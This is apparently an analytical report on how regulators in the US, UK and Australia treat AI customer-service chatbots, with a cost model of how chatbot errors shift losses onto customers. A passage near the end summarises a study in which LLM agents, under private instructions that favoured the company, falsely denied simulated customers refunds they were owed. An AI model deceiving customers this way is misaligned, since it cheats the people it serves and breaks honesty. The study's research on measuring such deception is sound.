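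The CFPB went further in its press release, advising banks not to make a chatbot their main customer service channel when it was "reasonably clear" that the chatbot couldn't meet customers' needs. It didn't say how many customers a chatbot would have to fail before this became clear.

### Why banks use them anyway

The bureau acknowledged that chatbots answer immediately and work around the clock, but it emphasised cost, citing savings of about $0.70 per interaction, or $8 billion a year. These numbers come from a 2017 Juniper Research forecast, so they don't show what banks actually saved.

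The bureau also suspected that some companies might prefer automated systems because these systems are less likely than employees to waive a fee or negotiate. This could be true, but the bureau cited only an article about software that sets apartment rents. A bank could just as easily program a chatbot to waive every first late fee.

Banks have a reasonable case for using chatbots. Someone who loses a card at two in the morning needs to lock it at once, and a simple chatbot can do that. The bureau accepted that chatbots may be useful for basic questions. If half of Erica's billion interactions were balance checks and similar requests, employees would have had more time for difficult cases, unless the bank cut their jobs. In a Lloyds survey published in September 2025, 59% of financial institutions reported measurable productivity gains from AI of all kinds, up from 32% a year earlier, according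 to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*.

Banks have also moved beyond the chatbots in the 2023 complaints. In *The Mills Review*, a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) explains that newer systems can interpret more varied language and draw on product information. He also expects AI to help firms notice earlier when a customer is in difficulty. He cites a global survey in which customer support was the most common use of AI in financial firms' dealings with customers, at 74%. The survey shows that firms find these systems worth adopting, but it doesn't show whether customers get correct answers.

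### What has happened to the bureau

The CFPB has since marked its press release and blog post as archived, with a warning that they may be outdated. The report carried no such notice in July 2026. In May 2025 the bureau also withdrew 67 guidance documents on other subjects. None of this changed the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which Congress wrote into law. But the bureau now does much less to enforce that ban, which matters more than the archiving or the withdrawals.

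GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, gives the most recent figures on the bureau's staffing and enforcement. The bureau's staff fell by 679 people between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. Under its new priorities, the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new enforcement case, down from between 8 and 56 a year in the past. The bureau told the auditors that the changes would reduce the regulatory burden and respect the limits of its legal authority.

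The bureau also has less money, because Congress lowered its maximum annual funding from $785.4 million to $446 million in 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns staff of upcoming layoffs due to GOP funding cuts*.

Deeper cuts depend on the courts and the Senate. The Trump administration first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the bureau's staff, then proposed cutting about two-thirds. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the administration from carrying out the second plan immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). The next month, a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that pauses the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In August the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over as acting director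 (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026).

It is unclear who will take over the bureau's work. The bureau plans to give less attention to companies that states have "ample authority" to supervise, but the GAO found that it hadn't defined this phrase or identified the companies. It has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with states. Fox Rothschild's *The GAO report on the CFPB reorganization*, written for banks and other financial companies, predicts more action by groups of states and more private lawsuits based on the bureau's legal theories. States may well do some of the bureau's work, but customers' protection will then depend more on where they live. Private lawsuits are unlikely to help someone who paid a $30 fee because of a bank's chatbot.

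### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain addresses the problem through a broader rule, the Consumer Duty, which has been in force since July 2023. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way customers can understand, provide support that meets their needs and monitor the results.

A doom loop would breach this rule more easily than the American one, because a bank could fail to support a customer properly even if every sentence from its chatbot were true. A bank that recorded only its containment rate would also struggle to meet the monitoring requirement, because that rate doesn't show whether customers' problems were solved. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the duty could also push firms to tell customers when they are using AI.

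The FCA has argued that it doesn't need separate rules for AI because the Consumer Duty and its rules on senior managers' responsibilities can already handle the risks, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025). It was replying to some respondents to its consultation on financial advice, who wanted defined standards for AI, including standards on liability, because AI could make errors or leave out information.

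A month later, MPs on the Treasury Committee disagreed with this approach. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), called for clearer guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable for harm. They criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA to publish the guidance by the end of 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported.

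The committee was also concerned about the companies that supply AI to banks. Britain had set up a system for supervising critical suppliers more than a year earlier, but the government had not yet placed any company under it, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*. A bank may be responsible for its chatbot's answers, but it has limited power to inspect a large model developer, and a regulator with legal powers could ask for information that the bank can't get.

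The committee received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It did not measure harm to customers. Submissions like these can show what experts and companies worry about, but not whether bank customers receive more wrong answers than before.

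Mills reached a more favourable conclusion about the existing rules in July 2026. He drew on 140 written submissions, in which respondents wanted help interpreting the rules rather than changes to them. Many respondents were firms, which have an interest in avoiding new obligations, and Mills was not a neutral judge of the Consumer Duty because he had helped to create it. His argument is still plausible, because a rule about outcomes doesn't need rewriting every time the technology changes, although such a rule works only if someone checks the outcomes.

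He was more demanding about human oversight. He thought a firm that claims to have a person "in the loop" must specify what that person is supposed to do, what information they receive and when they can intervene. He expected firms to automate routine and reversible tasks first and to keep people involved in complex complaints and disputed transactions. That would protect customers in the cases the CFPB worried about most, as long as the system recognises disputes.

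The FCA's *AI consumer research* surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. About 26% of UK adults trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few knew that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. The survey measured people's willingness to rely on AI, not the accuracy of its advice.

The FCA has since published two sets of guidance within the committee's deadline. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its work with firms that are testing AI. The guidance is meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or use AI agents. O'Hanlon's *FCA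 emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026) highlighted the FCA's warning that firms must communicate transparently.

### Australia's review of company policies

For *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reviewed how 23 licensed financial and credit companies used AI and managed the risks to consumers. Nearly half had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even fewer had policies on telling customers about their use of AI. Most of the AI in use helped employees with decisions or made work more efficient, but around 60% of the companies planned to use more AI.

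ASIC inferred from this that companies might adopt customer-facing AI faster than they learned to control it. The inference is reasonable, but whether a company has a written policy doesn't show how often its chatbot is wrong. A company might test its chatbot carefully without a policy, or have an excellent policy and ignore it. The review is also two years old, so many of these companies have probably changed their systems and policies since.

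ASIC wrote to the industry about the subject again on May 8, 2026, around the same time that APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, issued a similar warning. *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Mallesons, notes that AI can produce plausible but invented answers and that its use in consumer services creates a wide range of risks.

### A direct comparison with human chat

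Britain's Lending Standards Board, an industry standards body with no statutory powers, came closest to testing customers' experience. It sent mystery shoppers to financial companies' webchats, where some dealt with chatbots and others with employees. In the results, published in May 2025, employees did considerably better.

| What shoppers reported | Live chat with an employee | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
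| Felt that their circumstances were understood | 74% | 35% |
| Felt that signs of vulnerability were addressed | 50% | 31% |

These figures appear in Credit Connect's *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs*. According to the Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), 57% of chatbot users felt that the system picked up on signs of financial difficulty, also a lower share than among live chat users.

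A customer who asks when a payment is due and mentions losing a job may be entitled to help with repayments. If the chatbot answers only the question, it may give the right date without mentioning the help. The customer could then miss the payment and pay a fee that the bank would have waived.

The board's figures, however, are based on how the shoppers felt and don't show whether the replies were accurate. Even among shoppers who used live chat with employees, only half felt that signs of vulnerability were addressed.

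The results may also understate how well current systems perform. Shoppers had 89% of their excellent experiences in webchats that allowed free-flowing dialogue, and 74% of their poor ones in chats made up entirely of templates. Language models let customers write freely, so they might narrow the gap. It is hard to know by how much, because employees also talk freely, and shoppers may have been responding to the person rather than the format.

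## What telecom regulators have found about AI customer service

Ofcom, Britain's telecom regulator, spent much of 2026 examining how AI affects phone and broadband customers. In September it concluded that its current rules are good enough for now, although it expects AI to raise new problems soon. The consumer group Which? and the trade body Comms Council UK had both asked Ofcom for guidance on applying those rules.

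### Ofcom's inquiry

Ofcom called for evidence on customer-facing AI in telecoms on January 27, 2026, with replies due by March 10. The inquiry covered AI used in sales, support, account management and complaints, but not uses such as running the network, according to Choose's *Ofcom examines how AI could change the telecoms customer experience*. Ofcom asked how companies and customers were using AI, what opportunities and risks it created, and whether the rules needed to change to support innovation or protect consumers.

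Ofcom might also consider whether its rules for people in vulnerable situations are adequate, and what to do for customers who don't feel comfortable using AI, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Examines Impact of AI on the Experience of UK Telecoms Customers* (2026).

Ofcom gathered written responses, met interested groups such as Comms Council UK and surveyed the public. The responses are useful because companies know things about their chatbots that outsiders can't see, but they choose what to disclose. Neither the responses nor the survey can show how often a chatbot is right.

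Some of the worst service may come from older technology. At an event in Parliament in June, Ofcom's Cristina Luna-Esteban said that many telecom companies use rule-based chatbots and that these often serve customers poorly, according to *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026). The report is from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Ofcom and three other British regulators. If Luna-Esteban is right, replacing these chatbots with language models could help many customers, and a rule that covered only language models would miss a lot of bad service.

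### How many people use telecom chatbots

About 23% of adult internet users in the UK had used an AI chatbot in the previous twelve months, according to Ofcom figures (Jackson, 2026). Retailers' chatbots were the most widely used (11%), followed by those of financial companies and utilities (8% each) and telecom companies (6%).

Ofcom also asked whether respondents had used AI for telecom matters more generally, which could presumably include asking ChatGPT about a broadband deal. About 8% had done so. About 6% had used AI to resolve a telecom problem, 3% to compare prices or services and 2% to make a complaint.

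The 2% are people who used AI to help them complain, and their complaints may not have been about AI. Someone who asked ChatGPT to write a letter about a broken router would count. Comms Council UK expects more customers to write complaints this way, which could increase the workload of customer service teams.

The 6% who had used a telecom company's chatbot would be about 3 million people, if the UK has roughly 50 million adult internet users. This may be an underestimate. BT, which owns the mobile and broadband brand EE, says that EE's chatbot Aimee handles about 60,000 conversations a week, according to Which? (2026). That comes to

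60,000 × 52 = 3,120,000 conversations a year.

Ofcom's survey implies that all telecom chatbots together have about as many users as a single company's chatbot has conversations in a year. Both figures could be right, because one customer can have several conversations. But the survey may also have missed people who forgot they had used a chatbot or thought they were talking to a person.

Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. If each of the 3 million had one conversation and the chatbots were wrong in 5% of them, the rate assumed for the invented company, 150,000 people a year would get a wrong answer.

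### Do telecom chatbots solve problems?

The companies' own figures are encouraging. BT reports that Aimee resolves about 50% of its conversations. Vodafone reports that an upgraded version of its chatbot, Tobi, resolves about 60% at the first attempt, though this version had not launched in the UK when Which? wrote its response in March. Across all their channels, mostly phone calls, BT resolved 44% of customers' problems at the first attempt in 2024 and Vodafone resolved 54%.

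The chatbots' figures are slightly better than those for people, but Which? thinks the outcomes may be broadly similar and warns that the figures come from different sources and measure slightly different things. Chatbots also probably get easier questions, since customers with complicated problems are more likely to phone. And if BT counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying, as some software does, the 50% includes people who gave up.

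Which? also found that Aimee could fail on a simple question. When asked "what type of broadband do I have?", it asked whether the customer wanted to upgrade or take out a new package. Aimee treated a question about the customer's account as a sales enquiry, but one example can't show how often this happens.

### The rules that already apply

Ofcom relies mainly on its General Conditions, the rules that companies must follow to provide telecom services in the UK. It can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaking them. The conditions apply to the company whether a person or software deals with the customer. The table summarizes the most relevant conditions in simplified form.

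| Condition | What the company must do | How an AI system could cause a problem |
|---|---|---|
| C1: contracts | Give customers the main terms and a short summary before they commit | It signs up a customer without providing the summary |
| C2: information | Publish clear information about prices and terms | It quotes a price that differs from the published one |
| C3: billing | Charge accurately for the services it provides | It adds an extra that the customer didn't order |
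| C4: complaints | Deal with complaints fairly and promptly, and belong to an independent dispute scheme | It treats a complaint as a question and never records it |
| C5: vulnerable customers | Have a policy for treating vulnerable people fairly, and follow it | It overlooks a customer's remark about relying on the line for medical help |

The complaints rule probably matters most to someone who has already received a wrong answer. Ofcom defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction to which the customer expects a response, even if they don't say so. A customer can therefore complain without using the word "complaint". An employee would usually recognise "this is the third time you've charged me for a phone I sent back" as a complaint, but a chatbot that replies with a link to the returns page has not treated it as one.

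If a chatbot doesn't record a complaint, the customer may have to wait longer for outside help. Ofcom doesn't settle individual disputes. Customers can take them to a dispute scheme for free, but usually only after the company has had several weeks to deal with the complaint, and the company may argue that those weeks haven't started if the complaint wasn't recorded. The two main schemes are CISAS and the Communications Ombudsman. Ofcom's *How our consumer supervision work protects telecoms customers* lists quarterly results for both.

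The General Conditions don't cover every wrong answer. If a chatbot gives an existing customer false instructions for resetting a router, the customer may lose an hour without the provider breaching any of the Conditions. General consumer law covers some of the wrong answers that the Conditions don't, particularly false statements that affect a customer's decision to buy or cancel.

### Why Ofcom left the rules alone

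Ofcom published its initial assessment on September 25. In *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have on the experience* (2026), Ofcom says its current rules give companies "sufficient certainty to invest and innovate responsibly" with customer-facing AI. The regulator plans to keep talking to companies and consumer groups, help companies understand how the rules apply, and act quickly if evidence of harm emerges.

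There is a good case for this because the General Conditions, like the Consumer Duty for financial firms, already apply to AI and don't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Ofcom had also seen few complaints about chatbots.

But certainty for companies does not necessarily protect customers. Complaints are a poor guide to errors, so Ofcom would need to test the chatbots or require companies to share their own test results.

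Ofcom expects new difficulties soon, including with transparency, accountability and meaningful consent. Transparency is the simplest of these, since a company only has to tell customers that they are talking to AI.

Accountability is harder, at least for small companies that buy chatbots from vendors. The General Conditions make the telecom company responsible to Ofcom, but Comms Council UK reports that its members are unsure how they share responsibility with a vendor whose tool behaves unpredictably, or how closely a small company should monitor the tool.

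Consent becomes a problem when customers have their own AI agents. An agent might choose a broadband deal and prepare the purchase for its user to approve, and later versions might watch the user's account and switch them to better deals, as Jackson described. Suppose the agent picks the cheapest deal and overlooks a large exit fee. The telecom company gave the right information before the sale, but only the agent read it. The customer technically agreed to a contract they knew little about, and it would be difficult to blame the company for that.

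Ofcom has since started to address this with other regulators. On October 30, it and the other DRCF members published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces the statement.

### What Which? and Comms Council UK wanted

Comms Council UK, which represents telecom companies, including many small ones, opposed new General Conditions for AI. The consumer group Which? wanted Ofcom to apply the existing conditions firmly and to publish guidance on AI agents, as the CMA had done for consumer law, but it didn't ask for new conditions either.

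Which? asked for three things under those conditions. Companies should tell customers when they are dealing with a language model. Chatbots must clearly explain how to reach a person. Companies must also design chatbots that vulnerable people can use, and record how they have done so in their policies on vulnerable customers.

Its main worry was that companies would rely on chatbots and cut back on employees. This would be hardest on people who struggle with digital technology, but others would mind too. Which? cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Mintel in which 82% of consumers preferred a human customer service representative to an AI chatbot. This is good evidence of what people prefer, but not of whether humans or chatbots give better answers.

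Comms Council UK arguably went further than Which? on access to a person. It thought customers should be able to reach an employee whenever they ask for one, when they are or may be vulnerable, and when a decision involves debt, disconnection, a serious complaint or a major change to their service. It also asked Ofcom for examples of cases that AI shouldn't handle alone, so that companies could avoid trapping customers in a loop.

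The main disagreement is over how binding these measures should be. Which? wanted Ofcom to treat a clear way to reach a person as part of a company's duties on complaints. Comms Council UK preferred guidance and best practice, with new rules only if there was clear evidence of harm that the existing rules couldn't address.

The trade body's best argument is that a rule with a fixed cost would burden small companies more than large ones. If a new rule required an annual chatbot audit costing £100,000, a company with a million customers would pay 10p per customer, while one with 10,000 customers would pay £10 per customer and might give up on AI. Its customers would then lose benefits such as translation and help outside office hours.

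This is a reasonable objection to expensive audits, but not to everything Which? wanted. Telling customers that they are talking to AI costs almost nothing. Giving them a route to a person costs more because someone has to answer, but companies that follow the trade body's own advice will already be paying for that, so they probably wouldn't be much worse off if Ofcom required it.

Ofcom could learn a lot about who is right by sending mystery shoppers to check each chatbot's answers about bills and contracts and then ask to speak to a person. Guidance would probably be enough if nearly all companies did well. If many did badly, Ofcom could punish those that had broken existing rules, and the case for new rules would rest on harmful behaviour that the existing ones allow.

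The dispute schemes could also help by recording whether a chatbot's answer had contributed to each case.

### Why mistakes can cost telecom customers more

Some features of telecom services make wrong answers more expensive than they would be in a shop. The first is the length of contracts, which can tie British households in for up to 24 months. If a chatbot describes a £35 monthly deal as costing £30 and the customer signs up, they will pay

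£5 × 24 = £120

more than they expected. The contract summary should give the correct price, so a careful customer can catch the mistake in time. Someone who trusts the chatbot and skips the summary may not notice until the first bill, and leaving at that point could mean paying an exit fee.

Telecom companies also bill their customers every month, so a small mistake can repeat for years. An unwanted extra at £3 a month costs £36 a year, which is too little to justify a long phone call. Chatbots may not be much help with this yet. Which? thought that the telecom chatbots available in March couldn't process refunds and that customers with billing requests would probably end up on a page telling them to call. Calling gets them to a person, but they have to start again.

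Finally, a fault can cut off the customer's means of reporting it. Someone whose broadband fails can't use the company's webchat unless they have another connection, and someone whose only phone has lost service can't easily call. A voice agent that answers immediately could be very useful to a customer with a working phone. But if it sends them to a help page they can't open, they are worse off than if they had waited for an employee.

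A mistake at this stage can also cost the customer compensation. Most of Britain's large broadband companies belong to a voluntary scheme that automatically pays customers about £10 a day if a total loss of service lasts more than two full working days after they report it. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot on Monday that their broadband is dead. The chatbot suggests restarting the router and doesn't log a fault, so the customer phones on Thursday. If the company counts from Thursday, payments will start several days late, and the customer could lose about £50 even though the chatbot told them nothing false.

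Complaint handling was the main issue that O2 and Sky Mobile customers raised with Ofcom in the third quarter of 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026). The figures don't show whether AI was involved, but they suggest that some companies handled complaints poorly before AI agents became common. Automating complaint handling won't necessarily fix those problems.

### Australia and the United States

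Australia has more specific rules on complaints. In 2018 the communications regulator, ACMA, introduced a binding standard that gave telecom companies 15 working days to resolve most complaints and two for urgent ones, such as those about a problem that was worsening a customer's financial hardship. These deadlines help customers who have been given a wrong answer, because they don't have to prove that their wait was unreasonable.

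The standard's definition of a complaint is similar to Ofcom's, but a customer's first call to report a fault or ask for support counts as a complaint only if they say they want it to. If a chatbot mistakenly keeps classifying a customer's messages as new support requests, the company may never record a complaint and the deadline won't start. The delay would also be missing from ACMA's average of 5.9 days to resolve a complaint, so a company with a poor chatbot could look faster than it was.

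Since March 2024, an Australian standard has required telecom companies to help customers who can't pay their bills and to disconnect them only as a last resort. A chatbot that doesn't mention this help to a customer who needs it could put the company in breach of the standard.

In October 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into customer service at cable, broadband, phone and satellite television companies. It asked about customers' access to live representatives. The White House had announced the plan that August as part of a campaign against practices that waste people's time, and suggested that customers might get the right to reach a person by pressing a single button. Such a right would help customers stuck with an AI voice agent as much as those stuck in an old phone menu. But an inquiry only collects views, and companies would not have to change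 anything unless the FCC proposed and then adopted a rule.

The FCC's work on AI in 2024 was mostly about calls that companies and scammers make to the public. In February it confirmed that the legal restrictions on robocalls apply to calls with AI-generated voices, and in August it proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. These measures wouldn't help a customer who phones their broadband company and gets a wrong answer from its AI agent.

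## How errors become cheaper for the company than for its customers

Regulators in banking and telecoms largely leave companies to find and correct their own chatbots' mistakes. How hard a company tries will depend partly on how much those mistakes cost it, and they can cost the company much less than they cost its customers.

Cost externalization means arranging a business so that others bear part of the cost it causes. A factory does this when it dumps waste in a river instead of paying to treat it. A company with an inaccurate chatbot does it when customers lose money and time because of wrong answers and the company never compensates them.

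### The cost of one wrong answer

Suppose the invented company sells household appliances. Its AI agent tells the owner of a coffee machine to clean it with a fluid that ruins the pump. The customer loses an amount of money, L, and time worth T. A new pump costs $40, and the customer spends half an hour on the problem, which is worth $10 if an hour is worth $20. Nobody gains from the ruined pump or the lost time, so society's loss is

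L + T = $40 + $10 = $50.

The company's cost has two parts. It repays L for a share p of its wrong answers, which costs it pL on average. The compensation rate, p, is 0.1 on the earlier assumptions about how many customers notice a mistake, complain and win. The company also loses profit when customers leave, and K is the average amount per wrong answer. If 3% of the customers who get a wrong answer leave, and each would have brought in another $200 of profit, K is $6. The company's total cost is

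pL + K = 0.1 × $40 + $6 = $10.

So a mistake that costs society $50 costs the company $10. That $10 includes $6 for K, which is not part of the $50 because a customer who leaves will usually buy from a rival, and the rival gains roughly what the company loses. The company therefore bears only $4 of the $50 loss and its customers bear the other $46, though the company still considers the $6 when it decides how much to spend on accuracy.

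Over a year, 50,000 wrong answers would cost society $2.5 million and the company $500,000.

### Why the company turns down a worthwhile improvement

The company could cut its error rate from 5% to 2% by spending $900,000 a year on better software and testing. This would prevent

1,000,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 30,000 wrong answers.

Society would save 30,000 × $50 = $1.5 million, well above the cost. But the company would save only 30,000 × $10 = $300,000, leaving it $600,000 worse off, so it declines.

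The improvement costs $30 for each error it prevents. The company will turn down any improvement that costs more than $10 per error, although society would benefit from any under $50. It will still make cheap corrections. If rewriting an outdated help page costs $500 and prevents 1,000 errors, the company pays 50 cents to save $10 on each error.

To break even on the larger improvement, the company's cost per error would have to reach $30:

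$40p + $6 = $30, so p = 0.6.

The company would break even if it repaid customers for six in ten wrong answers instead of one in ten, or if K rose from $6 to $26. K depends mostly on how customers choose between companies.

p and K are separate in the model, but they are probably connected. A customer who never notices a mistake won't claim compensation or leave because of it, so the mistakes that are hardest to notice cost the company least in both compensation and lost customers.

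A limited development budget makes this worse, because money spent on accuracy can't be spent on features that bring in revenue. The CFPB warned that a bank might improve its chatbot's ability to promote financial products and neglect features that don't increase revenue.

### When a mistake earns money

The company's incentives are worse when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. If a customer returns a $40 kettle on time and the agent tells them they missed the deadline, the company keeps $40 that it owes the customer.

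If the agent had answered correctly, the company would have paid $40. Instead, it pays an average of $4 in compensation and loses $6 in business, so the wrong answer saves it $30.

The table compares the two mistakes with what would have happened if the agent had answered correctly.

| Average effect of one error | Ruined pump | Refused refund |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | −$46 | −$46 |
| Company | −$10 | +$30 |
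| Rival companies | +$6 | +$6 |
| Society as a whole | −$50 | −$10 |

The customer loses the same amount from the ruined pump as from the refused refund. Society loses less from the refused refund because the company keeps most of what the customer loses. Yet the company has a small reason to prevent the ruined pump and a larger reason to leave refund errors uncorrected. If 1,000 of its errors were wrongly refused refunds, correcting them would cost it $30,000 even if the software were free.

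A higher compensation rate would help, but it would have to be very high. At p = 0.6, the company would break even on the $900,000 improvement but would still earn $10 from each refused refund. That profit would disappear only at p = 0.85.

### Profit without a plan

A company can profit from its AI agent's errors without intending to. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds and wrongly pays another 1,000, each worth $40. The mistaken payments cost the company $40,000, and its accountants can find them by comparing refunds with orders. The mistaken refusals don't appear in the accounts, and few of the customers complain. The company corrects the payments and misses the refusals, so the remaining errors are all in its favour.

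The company has no financial reason to look for errors that benefit it, which may explain why they continue even though nobody decided to cheat customers. Profiting from these errors does not show that anyone intended them.

AI agents make intent harder to judge because a company can encourage false statements without asking for them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of 18 models with simulated customers. Each model first answered a neutral question about what a customer was owed. It then served that customer with a private instruction that favoured the company's interests but never mentioned lying. The test scored only the cases where the model's first answer was correct.

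On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of cases where the customer was owed something. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. When the researchers told the models to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%, although GPT-5.5 never lied.

A manager who tells an agent to keep refund costs down may therefore get false refusals from one model and honest answers from another. The manager may only have wanted the agent to be careful with money, but if refund costs fall, the instruction will seem to have worked, and the manager may never check why.

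### How hassle discourages claims

Companies were discouraging claims long before they used AI. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) presents a mathematical model of customer service with two levels. First-level employees can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to bring the claim to a manager, which takes extra time and is annoying. In the model, some claims are more serious than others, and some are false.

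A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects claims. First-level employees can offer $10, and reaching a manager costs a customer $25 in time and annoyance. A customer who is owed $30 could get only $20 more from the manager, so they take the $10 and give up. A customer who is owed $60 could get $50 more, so they keep going. Someone with a false $60 claim and a one-in-three chance of convincing the manager can expect to gain only about $17 more, so they also take the $10 and give up. The company has kept $20 that it owed the first customer and avoided paying more than $10 on the false claim.

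Dukes and Zhu's main result is that a company can make more profit with this arrangement. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) presents an earlier version of the model, in which the second level is profitable only if customers mind the hassle enough. Companies that depend on customers staying for years use the arrangement less, according to a University of Minnesota summary of the research.

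The evidence from real companies is thinner. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) describes research on customer service departments at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. One Indian call centre, working for a seller of language-learning products, did not allow first-level employees to give refunds. Callers who insisted had to phone the US headquarters during its business hours. But the researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports and didn't measure customer service across industries, according to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020). Their work explains how hassle can be profitable but doesn't show how many companies profit from it.

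They also warn that some groups can receive less compensation than others through the same process. Surveys suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may find it harder to pursue a complaint. If so, they would give up more often and receive less on average.

An AI agent can take over the first level of customer service if the company lets it approve refunds up to a limit. This could reduce hassle for customers, who wouldn't have to wait for the first reply, but it could also increase hassle, because a company can put an AI agent in front of its employees at little cost. A wrong answer can discourage claims more effectively than hassle, which deters only customers who know they have a claim. A customer who believes a false statement about the returns deadline has no reason to pursue a claim.

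### Sludge and the evidence from redress letters

Behavioural economists call this kind of friction "sludge". Richard Thaler, who used the word in his 2018 editorial *Nudge, not sludge*, told Quartz that sludge involved "friction and bad intentions". *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* defines it without mentioning intentions, as deterring an action by making the decision harder. This definition is more useful for chatbots, because a regulator can observe a loop much more easily than a motive.

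Small amounts of friction can have a large effect. *Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013) reports a randomised trial with a British financial firm that was writing to almost 200,000 former customers about problems in its sales process. Customers who felt the firm had misled them could phone for a refund, and everyone who phoned received one.

The researchers varied seven features of the mailing. The firm's own letter had a 1.5% response rate, while the best combination of changes, including a reminder, had a rate of almost 12%. On their own, clearer bullet points at the top raised the response rate by 3.8 percentage points. A sentence explaining that a claim would take only five minutes raised it by 1.4 points.

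The average refund due was £21. If everyone who responded received that amount, the firm's own letter would have led to payments of about

200,000 × 0.015 × £21 = £63,000,

compared with about £500,000 for the best version. The firm was contacting these customers voluntarily and cooperating with the regulator, so there is no reason to think it wrote a poor letter on purpose. It would still have saved more than £400,000 by leaving the letter alone.

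The 1.5% is not a compensation rate, because many of these customers had already received a refund and others had no complaint about the sale. But the trial does help test the cost model's assumption that p is the same for small and large losses. With the firm's own letter, customers due £50 or more were about as likely to respond as those due less than £10. The letter may not have made the amount clear enough, and customers would probably behave differently if they were owed thousands.

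*Motor finance redress scheme firm-led communications* (Belton, Human and colleagues, 2026) tested letters about compensation for car loans on around 10,000 people. Fairly small changes to the letters affected whether people intended to claim, but the study didn't observe whether anyone did.

Some evidence suggests that companies give worse treatment to customers who rarely complain. *Strategic Claim Payment Delays?* (Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues, 2025) found that property and casualty insurers paid claims more slowly after adverse events, which worked like an interest-free loan from their customers. The delays were more common among insurers that were short of capital or cash, whose customers were also less likely to complain to a regulator. These insurers may simply have needed the money, but having customers who rarely complained would have made the delays cheaper.

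Customers may also foresee that they will sometimes fail to claim money they are owed. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) cites a field experiment in which Rodemeier found that consumers knew they might not claim a rebate. A shopper who expects to forget a $20 rebate won't pay $20 extra to get it, so the company gains less when shoppers forget. Chatbot errors are probably harder to anticipate, because most people who buy a kettle aren't thinking about how the shop will handle a refund.

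Some friction is useful because it stops fraud. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes online merchants who pay even doubtful claims because a bad review would cost them more than the goods. One fruit seller earned about one yuan per order, so contesting a claim wasn't worth the labour. For these merchants, K is so high that they lose money by refusing even refunds they don't owe. Making claims easier would help honest customers, but it could also make such fraud more common.

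### What a conversation costs

Companies have a strong reason to keep customers away from employees. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (Moncus, 2024) puts the median cost of a contact at $13.50 when an employee helps by phone, chat or email, and $1.84 when customers serve themselves. People still quote Gartner's 2019 figures of $8.01 and about $0.10, which make self-service seem almost free.

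The $1.84 figure for self-service includes websites and apps, so an AI agent may cost more or less. The underlying model can be cheap, and the best one in the airline tests cost $0.39 per task. But companies also have to pay for the vendor's services and for staff to maintain the system. Gartner (2026) predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore employees cost. It expects vendors to stop subsidising prices and companies to use AI for more complicated requests. If this forecast is right, the savings may shrink.

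The savings also depend on what happens to customers whose problems the system doesn't solve. In Gartner's *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service* (2024), customer service leaders reported that self-service resolved 41% of issues on average, which leaves 59% unresolved.

| What the 59 customers do | Cost of self-service | Cost of employees | Total | Saving compared with 100 employee contacts |
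|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contact an employee | $184 | $796.50 | $980.50 | $369.50 |
| All give up | $184 | $0 | $184 | $1,166 |

The company saves about three times as much if all the customers give up as it does if none do. In practice some will give up and others won't, and the two Gartner figures come from different studies, so the amounts are illustrative. But on these figures, each customer who gives up saves the company $13.50, which leaves it $7.50 better off even if it loses an average of $6 in future profit from each of them.

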